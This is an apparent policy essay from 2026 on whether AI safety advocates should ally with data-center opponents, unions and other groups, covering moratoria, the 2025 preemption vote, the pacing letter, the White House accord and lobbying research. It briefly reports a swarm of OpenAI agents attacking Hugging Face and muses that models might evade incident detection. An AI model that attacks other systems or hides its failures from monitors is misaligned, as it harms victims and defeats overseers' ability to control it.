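The federal moratorium bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez is some evidence against Leicht's prediction, because it is a populist proposal with an international clause. It would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable protections, and Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presented the bill as a way to ensure "the safety of humanity". But Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* calls the text more scattershot than Sanders's statements on AI safety suggest. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and Leicht worries about which clauses would survive if it did.

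A signed treaty would give supporters of a ban a visible victory, but they might wait years for it. Partial victories can weaken a movement, as campaigners against nuclear weapons found. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. Radioactive fallout measurably declined and the protest movement shrank, but the superpowers went on testing underground. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a count of road deaths may be the number of serious incidents that developers must report under SB 53. That number could fall because models had become safer or because they had become better at avoiding detection.

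The evidence for drift is stronger and includes the change in Humans First's aims. PauseAI has kept asking for a pause, and its American branch turns away people who don't accept that demand. Apparently a group can resist drift if it controls who joins. An organization that signs another group's letter doesn't have that control. The Stop Data Centers Coalition already demands a moratorium, and its members would have good reason to keep demanding one even if frontier training moved to places that no moratorium covered.

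Leicht wrote before the data-center fights had spread very far, and his warning about capture assumes that safety advocates start out in charge, which they never were in this movement. The reply concludes that since an anti-AI movement is happening anyway, safety advocates should join and steer it. Leicht accepts that it is happening. He thinks advocates could help popularize it but couldn't get it to adopt demanding aims such as an international agreement, and that trying would mostly damage their own position. The reply says it is hard to imagine a group with exactly that much power, but such a group seems easy to imagine. A safety organization with a dozen employees could give a coalition of 500 groups well-known experts to quote and still have almost no say in the coalition's next letter.

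### Why small facts about water matter

Andy Masley, a former high school physics teacher in the effective altruism movement, is known for correcting false claims about AI's environmental impact. He also fears advanced AI, and people often ask why he doesn't leave them alone for the sake of AI safety, a question he answered at length in 2026.

Safety advocates ask the public to believe that machines may surpass human intelligence within a lifetime and could then take control or kill people. Most listeners can't check this, so they must judge whether the speaker is careful and honest. They also know that people with extreme beliefs sometimes use them to justify breaking ordinary rules. An advocate who repeats a false statistic about water because the cause is so important is doing this, which gives listeners a good reason to doubt the forecast about AI too. Masley adds that bad statistics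 attract careless thinkers, while AI safety needs people who can judge uncertain evidence.

Masley cites a headline that he considers perhaps the most influential ever written about data centers. It was about taps that had run dry near one, and the text beneath it described data centers as guzzling water. Almost any hurried reader would conclude that the servers had used up the neighbors' supply. According to Masley, the story was about the data center's construction and had nothing to do with its normal water use. The second half of the article moved to Arizona, where a drought had slowed home building and companies were also building data centers, but it gave no figures to connect the two.

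In this case, the claim that running the data center emptied the taps is false, but building on a large site can damage the water supply nearby. *Andy Masley on the data center backlash* (2026), the description of a podcast interview with him, acknowledges that this happens occasionally and that data centers also cause noise and air pollution. The town board should care which explanation is correct, because a limit on cooling water would do nothing for a family that lost its water to construction. A rule that made developers test nearby wells before digging, and pay for any they spoiled, might have helped.

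A second mistake was a calculation in Karen Hao's bestselling book *Empire of AI* that greatly overstated a data center's water use. The Carnegie Endowment, introducing an interview with Masley, puts the error at a factor of 1,000, while the podcast Chain of Thought puts it at 4,500. Either error is large enough to make a minor user of water look alarming. The disagreement suggests that corrections to such figures also need checking.

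Masley thinks these errors also harm AI safety more directly. He estimates that a chatbot prompt uses only about as much energy as ten Google searches. People who believe chatbots are terribly wasteful tend to conclude that AI is also useless, and some refuse to use it. They then don't see how quickly the models improve, which he considers the easiest argument for taking the danger seriously. This may be true of many people, but not of everyone. At the London march in February, some of the crowd chanted about both AI slop and not wanting to die.

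He says he is not very confident in his opinions. He considers the backlash neutral to somewhat negative for AI safety, partly because he doubts that it slows frontier training and partly because voters may accept a moratorium as a substitute for rules on models. He knows of no AI safety group that spreads the false figures, and nobody senior in the field has asked him to stop correcting them. He wants safety advocates to talk with data-center opponents and treat them as intelligent friends who are wrong about one question. He also allows that a national moratorium might be good policy if it came with strict export controls to limit China's ability to catch up.

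These concessions narrow the disagreement considerably. If no safety group is spreading false figures itself, Masley's complaint applies only to groups that would endorse false figures from others. He also has no data showing that an error about water makes people less willing to believe a warning about AI. The effect is plausible, and it is probably strongest among experts and legislative staff, who check such claims. A resident who opposes a data center for several reasons may not mind that one of them was wrong.

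### Correcting the campaign from inside

One reply to Masley is that a safety organization can join a campaign and still correct its errors. Whether this works depends a good deal on timing. Before the letter goes out, the organization can ask the drafters to remove a bad figure or to replace "data centers drain wells" with a sentence about construction. These changes help the campaign, because a developer's lawyer will find it much harder to answer a resident who describes mud in her water than one who predicts an empty aquifer. But once a coordinator has collected several hundred signatures, they have little reason to reopen the text for one small group.

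Corrections after publication are more awkward. Suppose a safety organization signs a campaign's statement, then announces that the water figure in it is ten times too high. The developer can quote the correction at the next zoning hearing as an admission by the campaign's own side. Residents who have given up their evenings for months will feel, with some justice, that their ally has helped the developer. If the organization keeps quiet to avoid this, it is tolerating the false claim, which is what Masley objects to.

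The problem is worse when the false claim is the main reason people joined the campaign. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* says that local campaigns tend to focus on excessive water use, which it describes as a greatly exaggerated problem. A campaign can easily correct a detail in the seventh paragraph of a letter, but it could lose many of its members if it dropped its main grievance. The partners may also dispute the safety organization's own claims. The same article notes that some critics of AI regard warnings about extinction as part of the industry's hype, and they could say so in public while the safety organization was correcting the claims about water.

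Under Masley's standard, therefore, an organization that won't repeat a false figure can't honestly sign a letter that contains it. It can still speak at the same hearing and give its own reasons, but without several hundred co-signers.

### Persuading the people who build AI

Careful factual claims are most useful with people who can recognize them, many of whom work at AI companies or in government. Advocates who want to keep a distance fear losing access to these people. For example, a safety organization might want a company to let outsiders observe how it trains its models. That becomes harder to arrange if the organization has just signed a letter calling the company's data centers one of the biggest threats of the generation.

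In another article, Leicht recommended a deal on preemption and frontier safety with the "tech right", his term for the industry-friendly officials around Trump, such as David Sacks. He argued that these officials at least understood the technology. If popular anger drove them out, populists with a poor grasp of AI would probably replace them, and policy could get worse even by safety advocates' standards. But he also explained that the tech right has the most influence on issues voters don't care about. The November 2026 ballot results suggest that voters now care about AI, so access to these officials may be worth less than when he wrote.

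The best evidence for persuading insiders is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement signed by about 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026. They warned that AI research might soon be automated and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control the systems. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing down together. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organize the statement. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for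 a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favorably. Sam Altman said that same week that the industry might have to pace itself.

The London marchers had asked Altman and Amodei for a statement in favor of a pause. Encode helped get Amodei to sign something milder. The employees asked for a way to slow AI development later, but not for a slowdown now. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely and expects catastrophe unless something changes, praised this restraint. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* he credits the letter's success partly to the word "pacing", which has fewer negative associations than "pause", and partly to the drafters' decision not to spell out the full existential danger. The signers still disagreed about pacing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panic.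 Leicht fears that a popular coalition would push extinction out of the message, but the organizers of the employees' letter softened that message themselves to suit an audience of AI researchers.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately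 committed to giving evaluators this access.

It is hard to say how much credit safety advocates deserve for this. Amodei gives events as his reasons, and watching a swarm of agents break into another company may have persuaded him without any lobbying. But his account of the attack links to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and he names METR as a possible evaluator. METR's staff could investigate the attack and explain it to him because they already had the skills and the companies' trust. That is a reasonable case for keeping some organizations well away from street politics.

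### What the White House accord left out

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's proposal, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators as well. Governments were harder to persuade. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

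On September 29 Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of commitments. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

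The accord is substantial on paper, since it includes the outside audits that California lost with SB 1047, but it is voluntary, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, so one company's audit may be much less strict than another's. A company that dismissed its auditor the following week might be embarrassed, but it wouldn't be breaking the law.

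Amodei seems to agree that voluntary promises are not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put evaluators inside every frontier company, and set speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without adequate human control. He also wrote that pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, although Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Advocates who want audits therefore have close to complete agreement from the head of a leading company, but those who want a halt to superintelligence have not persuaded even this unusually receptive executive. In December Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the best safety practice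 that Anthropic offers "woefully inadequate" and objected that the company is still racing toward superintelligence to set an example.

Amodei's law would have to pass Congress, where voters count for more than good relations with AI companies. Leicht's own account of Washington helps explain why. He thinks Sacks attacked safety advocates freely because no Republican senator would mind, but was more careful about job losses and children's mental health because powerful Republicans share those worries and have voters behind them. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and Leicht gives much of the credit to popular opposition that Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had taken up. He concludes that safety advocates already have useful public support and should avoid spoiling it by trying to organize it. But Congress might ignore a law as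 technical as Amodei's unless an organized group of voters asks for it specifically.

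## The case for joining only on a single shared demand

Safety advocates can seek organized voters' support for a technical law without joining those voters' movement. The two groups can ask the same committee for the same measure and otherwise act independently, each with its own name, budget and message. Neither vouches for the other's reasons. The arrangement ends when the committee votes, and the groups may well oppose each other on the next bill.

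Under this approach, the safety organization would answer the moratorium coalition's email by declining to sign its letter, which includes paragraphs on water and electricity prices, and offering to send its own letter the same day. That letter would ask for the same moratorium on the ground that a halt to construction might slow the training of frontier models. The coalition would lose one signature out of several hundred and gain a second letter from people with a different reason, while the organization would have to defend only what it wrote. If the organization's staff doubt that a moratorium would slow training at all, they should stay out, because then the two groups don't share a demand. They might find another one. For example, a town board and a safety organization could both want developers to disclose which data centers will train frontier models.

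### Why opposing all of AI would shrink the coalition

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for something close to this in *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some people had urged them to campaign against AI art or robotic weapons as well, to give the public a simpler message against AI in general. They refused because the people who might support a ban on superintelligence disagree about AI art, drone warfare, self-driving cars and AI in schools. A campaign that required agreement on all these issues would lose a novelist who makes her covers with an image generator and an army officer who wants more drones, even though both might want superintelligence banned.

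These losses add up quickly. Suppose 60 of the 100 senators would vote for a ban on superintelligence, and the sponsors add five clauses on other subjects. If each clause drives away a tenth of the remaining supporters, the bill loses its majority with the second clause and has about 35 votes after the fifth.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Cold War as their historical example. The United States and the Soviet Union considered each other terrible threats but treated nuclear war as a different kind of threat, so they could set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperate on nonproliferation treaties without settling anything else. The comparison makes the safety advocates' case look a little stronger than it is. Both governments already feared nuclear war, and each could carry out its half of an agreement. Many data-center opponents don't fear superintelligence, and although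 a town's residents can offer votes, they have no superintelligence project to give up.

The arithmetic also leaves out clauses that attract people. A union might support a testing law only because the same law protects its members' jobs, and legislators routinely assemble large bills this way. A clause is worth adding if it gains more votes than it loses. The case against bundling is therefore strongest for subjects that divide the ban's likely supporters, such as AI art, and weak for subjects few voters oppose, such as whistleblower protection. Data centers fall in between. Most Americans don't want one nearby, but the building trades want the work, and 62 senators have just voted to speed up the power supply.

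### Small groups that each represent one constituency

Leicht's worry about movements leads him to a similar plan. He would like many small organizations, each speaking on one kind of issue for one group, such as young people, workers whose jobs are changing, or artists who care about copyright. His model is Encode, which made progress by combining its reputation as a youth group with a campaign for laws against sexual images of children. In each policy fight, the groups with a stake would provide what he calls "cloud cover and political muscle".

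An illustrators' group that discusses only illustrators' rights has no broad platform for a new faction to capture. If it behaves badly, few people will blame the safety organizations, because nobody thinks of it as one. Encode co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, which is evidence that a group with a narrow constituency can work on frontier-model rules.

A group of illustrators might never ask for model testing, because most of its members would have what they wanted if AI companies agreed to pay for the work they train on. Safety donors could found a friendlier group, but the industry could then accuse it of astroturfing, a charge Leicht expects a safety movement to face. His plan probably works best with existing organizations that have their own members to please, and those organizations will decide for themselves which votes matter.

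### One slogan and five laws

Members of a coalition can share a slogan and mistakenly believe that they share a demand. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch coined the term "conflationary alliance" for a group whose members rally around the same word but understand it differently. The confusion makes the alliance larger, because anyone who attaches some meaning to the word can join.

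Critch came to the idea through conversations about consciousness. Between 2008 and 2018 he asked dozens of people, mostly academics, what they meant by the word, often pressing them for an hour or more. From the roughly thirty conversations he remembered, he listed 17 answers, including introspection, the feeling of being awake, and the sense of balance. Nearly everyone agreed that consciousness was valuable, and most seemed surprised when he told them what others had meant by it. He took few notes and calls his method extremely informal, so his counts are weak evidence about how people use the word, but the mechanism is plausible without them. He suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may work the same way but doesn't argue the point.

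Such an alliance tends to resist clarification, since a precise definition would divide it. The members may avoid the subject on purpose, or they may simply never have a reason to raise it. Suppose five groups sign a statement that reads "Stop unsafe AI":

| Who signs | What they find unsafe | The law they want |
|---|---|---|
| Residents near a planned data center | Exhaust from its backup generators | No large generators near homes |
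| A nurses' union | Hospital software that overrules nurses | A nurse's right to overrule the software |
| An illustrators' guild | Models that imitate its members' work | Permission and payment before training |
| A parents' group | Chatbots that children grow attached to | No companion chatbots for minors |
| A safety organization | Models that nobody can control | Outside testing before release |

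A joint statement listing the demands of five groups would do well at a rally, but it would let a legislator choose which demands to meet. A senator writing an AI safety bill could ban companion chatbots for minors, since they are the easiest to explain and have the fewest defenders, and tell reporters that she had answered the call of all five groups. The parents would be satisfied and leave the coalition, and the other four groups would lose an ally. For the next two years, the safety organization would hear that Congress had already dealt with AI safety.

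Now suppose the same five groups agree only that the Senate should reject a bill canceling all state laws on AI. Their reasons differ as much as before, but the senator has to vote yes or no, and a no vote gives all five what they asked for. Partners can check in advance whether they share a demand by separately writing down the sentence each wants the legislature to adopt and seeing whether the sentences match.

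A moratorium on data centers passes only half of that test, because residents and safety advocates could agree to start one but disagree about what should end it. New York's halt, for example, ends once the state has studied the local effects. A resident worried about her well might accept that ending, but a safety advocate would learn nothing from a good groundwater study about whether the next frontier model is under control.

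### Do allies need to understand the danger?

The objection that drastic measures need allies who understand the danger also applies to a single shared demand. One advocate who raised it in 2026 gave a pause agreed with China and a ban on private individuals owning more than eight GPUs as examples of measures that would help. Constituents' anger about power bills is unlikely to persuade legislators to adopt either. Legislators would first have to believe that the companies really intend to build superintelligence, partly by having AI improve itself, and that nobody knows how to control the result.

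The same advocate says that people easily misunderstand all of this, and that even employees of AI companies tend to picture a more skilled version of today's chatbots. In the advocate's view, the danger comes from a system that could automate science and outmaneuver its opponents. A speech about present harms keeps listeners thinking about chatbots, so the advocate would rather spend the time explaining that danger.

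The advocate concedes that alliances would make more sense if a helpful and politically realistic policy lacked only votes. People who would count a good auditing law as a success already have such a policy, but the objection still applies to those who think only a halt is enough, because they have none. Acting on a single demand at least lets a safety organization explain superintelligence in its own letter, which it could not do in a joint letter about water.

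The atmospheric test ban of 1963 is evidence for both sides. Parents who feared fallout in their children's milk helped build pressure for the treaty without needing a theory of nuclear strategy, but many of them stopped campaigning once they had it.

### How 99 senators came to vote together in 2025

The clearest American example of a single shared demand is the defeat of federal preemption in the summer of 2025. Republicans in Congress had added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax and spending bill, and the House passed it. The press called the ban a moratorium, but it applied to state laws, not to construction. *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025) reports that Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, wanted to prevent overregulation by the states and promote the American AI industry.

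Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on federal money, so a state could keep its AI rules if it gave up certain funds. Accounts differ on how much money was at stake. Insurance Journal (2025) says such a state would be excluded from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the wording put all $42 billion of the federal broadband program at risk.

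Cantwell's own account, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* adds legislators from all 50 states. They wanted to protect very different things:

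- Cantwell wanted states to be able to act against robocalls and deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people) and to regulate self-driving cars. She also wanted a national framework that would speed up American leadership in AI, which many safety advocates would not.
- Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was concerned about children's safety online and consumers' privacy. Her state is also the home of country music, whose performers want protection from AI imitations.
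- Other dissenting Republicans cited jobs and the rights of state governments, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).
- The Consumer Federation of America had its members call their senators. In its *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025), it described the states as the only governments making a serious attempt to protect consumers and workers.
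- Safety advocates wanted states to remain free to pass frontier-model rules. PauseAI took part, but Leicht considers its contribution tiny beside the campaign that Bannon led on the right.

The coalition demanded only that the ban fail, so its members did not have to agree on which state laws were good. Supporters of a law on robocalls and supporters of a law on frontier models both needed the ban to fail.

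The coalition still almost broke up. On the weekend before the vote, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban on state AI laws to five years and exempt some kinds of law. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* mentions exemptions for laws protecting children and country music performers. Blackburn would have won much of what she wanted, while states that passed frontier-model rules would still have faced the penalty. By the evening of Monday, June 30, she had abandoned the deal and was sponsoring an amendment with Cantwell to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 at about 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the ban.

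The 99–1 margin makes the coalition look stronger than it was. Cruz must have been among the 99, since Tillis was the only senator on the other side. Once the compromise had collapsed, the ban's supporters had little reason to go on record for it. The outcome seems to have depended a good deal on one senator changing her mind within a day, which she might not have done if the exemptions had been slightly wider.

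Safety advocates benefited within three months, when California enacted SB 53. Under the Senate's version of the ban, California could have passed that law only by giving up federal money.

After that victory, Republican leaders tried and failed in late 2025 to attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so in 2026 the industry still needed Congress to pass a general override. In the same order, Trump directed his advisers to draft an override that would leave in place state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure, and state governments' own use of AI.

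Those exemptions, like the ones offered to Blackburn, match the concerns of the larger groups. Under such a federal law, parents would keep their state's chatbot rules and residents could still fight a data center, but California might lose SB 53. Safety advocates can't count on their 2025 partners to oppose that law. They would do well to ask those partners, before a bill exists, whether they would still oppose preemption if their own issue were exempt.

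### Thirty-three principles from New Orleans

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, has tried both a single demand and a bundle. Its Statement on Superintelligence, from September 2025, called only for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute counts about 134,000 signatures. Early signers included Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, as well as the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

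Four months later, on January 26–28, 2026, the institute held a meeting in New Orleans. About 90 political, religious and community leaders gathered at a Marriott and learned who else was coming only when they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relies on reporting by The Verge. The organizers kept out technology executives, whom they had welcomed to an earlier conference at Asilomar in 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), a version of the group's declaration headed with the meeting's dates, says that the institute wrote the preamble. In the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) says that the declaration came out of several in-person workshops and that the coalition ratified it in New Orleans.

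The result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), came out on March 4 and contains 33 principles under five headings. The third repeats the September statement's prohibition on superintelligence almost word for word. Others would require off switches, forbid systems that copy or improve themselves without human control, and require independent review before anyone builds highly autonomous systems. The rest range much more widely, from labels on AI-generated content to criminal penalties for some executives and a rule that AI must not replace family and friendship. The declaration doesn't mention data centers, water or electricity prices, so it contains little about the main complaints of the largest group of people angry at the AI industry.

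Bengio, Bannon, Beck and Rice signed the declaration too, but they had already accepted the one-sentence version. The longer text seems to have attracted mainly organizations. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it, as did the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. A teachers' union can more easily explain to its members why it signed a statement about children and chatbots than one about superintelligence alone. By late November 2026, 313 organizations and 908 individuals supported the declaration, including Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division.

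It is less clear what all of these signers agreed to. Hardin lists the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the country's main federation of unions, among the supporters. But the Tech Institute attached its own statement, which supports "the spirit of the Principles", endorses the five headings, and sets out eight policies. These include stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection, and a voice for workers in AI research, but none concerns superintelligence. The Tech Institute also wants people to recognize that AI has limitations and can't replace workers' hands-on knowledge in many jobs, while safety advocates mostly worry about how few limitations future systems may have. The Tech Institute deserves credit for putting its reading in writing, which members of a conflationary alliance seldom do. But a senator counting the unions that support a ban on superintelligence still couldn't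 count the Tech Institute among them.

The institute's poll has a similar problem. In February 2026 it surveyed 1,004 likely voters, and 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone has proved it safe. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that respondents saw pairs of opposing statements. This is a reasonable way to find out which of two positions people prefer, but it can't show whether they would give up anything for a prohibition or would be just as pleased with a law on chatbots.

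Most of the visible activity since March has been the institute's own. Its advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, had a budget of up to $8 million and began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. On March 9 the institute announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had told Florida's agencies to work with it on training for crisis counselors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The work in Florida may help some families, but it addresses the declaration's principles on children and does not advance the one on superintelligence.

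Joe Allen, a co-founder of Humans First, was surprised by the range of people in New Orleans and said they had quickly agreed on the main safety concerns. But his organization later adopted a charter about citizens' rights and local control of data centers. The declaration doesn't name a bill, so the signers haven't had to choose between the principle they care about and the other 32.

### Research on coalitions of unlike groups

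Whether an alliance of unlikely partners sways legislators depends on how many others are lobbying on the issue. In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. She counts a coalition as diverse if it combines different kinds of interests, such as businesses and charities. On issues that attracted many lobbyists, more diverse coalitions were significantly more likely to get the policy they wanted. On issues with few lobbyists, they were less likely to. Junk reasons that when many groups are lobbying, policymakers worry about angering people and so value broad support, and coalition partners have more reason to overcome their differences. When few are lobbying, she argues, diverse partners still have trouble working together but get little of that benefit.

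If the same holds in the United States, a broad range of partners would have helped in the preemption fight, when hundreds of organizations were writing to senators, but it might hurt when committee staff are deciding what an auditor of frontier models should be allowed to see. Few groups lobby on such details, and a safety organization may do better working on them alone or with two or three partners who know the subject.

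In *Prioritized Interests* (2017), Geoffrey Lorenz collected the positions that organizations took on 4,757 bills in Congress between 2005 and 2014. He sorted the organizations into 430 industries and causes and counted how many of these interests stood on each side of a bill. Three drug companies would count as one interest, while a health insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group would count as three. He then subtracted the number of opposing interests from the number of supporting ones and looked at which bills committees took up.

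Lorenz reports in his own summary, LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, that a diverse coalition substantially improved a bill's chances in committee. The campaign contributions of the interests behind a bill made almost no difference, and large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things being equal. His explanation is that committee chairs have little time and treat a diverse coalition as a sign that a bill could get through the later stages. Diversity mattered more when different parties controlled Congress and the White House, as they will from January 2027.

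By this measure, another environmental group adds nothing to a letter that a hundred of them have already signed. A safety organization with a dozen employees could add a new interest, so it has more to offer than its size suggests. A separate letter would work as well as a joint one, because Lorenz counted the positions that organizations took, whether or not they cooperated.

Lorenz's results are correlations, and varied groups may gather around bills that already look promising. He controlled for some of this, including the number of groups that lobbied and the sponsor's party. His sample also leaned toward bills that made the news or moved forward. About 21 percent of them got through committee, against 7 percent of all bills, and he thinks this skew probably made the effects look smaller than they are. The greater limit for safety advocates is that he measured only whether bills got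 through committee. A bill that does can still fail on the floor or in the other chamber, or be vetoed by the president.

Bipartisan signatures may matter less than they seem to. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) examined comments that groups had signed together on nearly 350 proposed federal rules. Agencies favored the recommendations of coalitions of different kinds of organizations, but not those of bipartisan coalitions as such. A letter signed by a union and a church might therefore impress an agency more than one signed by both Bannon and Rice. Members of Congress may see this differently because they have voters to think about. In *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (Grossmann 2025), the political scientist Jesse Crosson describes American groups that increasingly take positions outside their expertise to support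 one party's coalition, which historically has been a poor way to change policy.

The closest historical parallel to the single-demand approach is in Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), a study of people who lobbied for the poor before the welfare reform of 1996. They made up for having little money by working with groups unlike themselves, choosing partners separately for each issue. One proposal, the family cap, would have denied extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Opponents of abortion feared that the cap would lead to more abortions, so they sided with liberal groups they fought on almost everything else. In September 1995 moderate senators removed the cap from their bill. The welfare law that Congress passed the next year still let states impose a cap, and it set time limits on benefits, which most advocates for the poor opposed. A case study like this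 can show how such partnerships work, but not how often they succeed.

The coalitions in the family cap and 2025 preemption fights both won by blocking something. Blocking is easier in Congress, as Lorenz also points out, because opponents can stop a bill at any stage. It suits partners with different goals, who can oppose the same bill for their own reasons. But a new law has to specify who tests a model, for which dangers, and what happens if the model fails. Partners who agreed that states should be free to regulate AI could easily disagree about each of these.

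Residents who want to keep a data center out often need only to block it, but safety advocates mostly want laws that don't exist yet. The preemption victory gave advocates only the chance to pass such laws. The easiest way to learn who would help is to send a draft AI testing law to a few unions, artists' groups and environmental organizations and see which would lobby for it as written.

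## What unions, artists and environmental groups want from AI policy

AI safety advocates seeking support for a draft law on testing frontier models would approach groups that already have their own demands about AI. A nurses' union wants a say over the software in its members' hospitals, and an actors' union wants consent and payment for digital copies of performers. Few of these groups have campaigned for model testing, and some represent the workers who build the data centers that others want to stop.

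### Who gets the jobs

Organized labor is divided over data centers mainly because the jobs they create and the jobs AI threatens belong to different people, as Ginny Hogan writes in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). Electricians and plumbers are working on data centers now, while office workers and professionals fear losing their jobs to AI later. American spending on data center construction has more than quadrupled since 2020. In April 2026 North America's Building Trades Unions, the federation of construction unions, signed a labor agreement with OpenAI and Oracle for a data center campus in Michigan, where about 700 union tradespeople were soon working.

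Some union locals now rely heavily on data center work. In AP's *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026), union officials estimate that data centers account for at least 40 percent of their members' hours in central Ohio and at least half at the Washington-area local of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW). A boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania recruited no apprentices for four years while the area's power plants shut down, but it is now assembling a class of more than 200.

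Building trades unions lobby against bans on data centers. The IBEW has asked its 900,000 members to urge their elected officials to oppose any moratorium (Hsu 2026, *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*). In Maine, unions supported a bill to study possible restrictions on data centers but withdrew their support when legislators added the temporary ban that Governor Mills later vetoed (E&E News, *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*). The unions also oppose measures much milder than a ban. AP found them working against proposed standards in Illinois that would have required data centers to supply their own energy, and against ending a sales-tax exemption in Virginia.

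People disagree about how long the jobs will last. Don Slaiman of the IBEW's Washington-area local told Hsu that his union has contracts running years ahead and that its members will keep upgrading the equipment after the buildings open. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* says that traveling workers often fill the best-paid construction jobs, and it cites a power company's estimate that data centers create 100 times fewer jobs per unit of power than other industries. Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's building trades council, finds the complaint about temporary jobs odd, since a construction career is "a string of temporary jobs".

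Stephen Lerner, who has organized workers for fifty years, thinks the data center boom could even weaken the construction unions. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he writes that unions represented 80 percent of construction workers at the end of the Second World War and represent 11 percent now. He argues that very large projects draw the remaining union members to the highest-paying sites, and nonunion firms take over the ordinary work they leave behind, as he says happened when Washington built its Metro system. He may be right, but an apprentice who needs a job this year has little reason to refuse one because it might reduce the union's market share in 2040.

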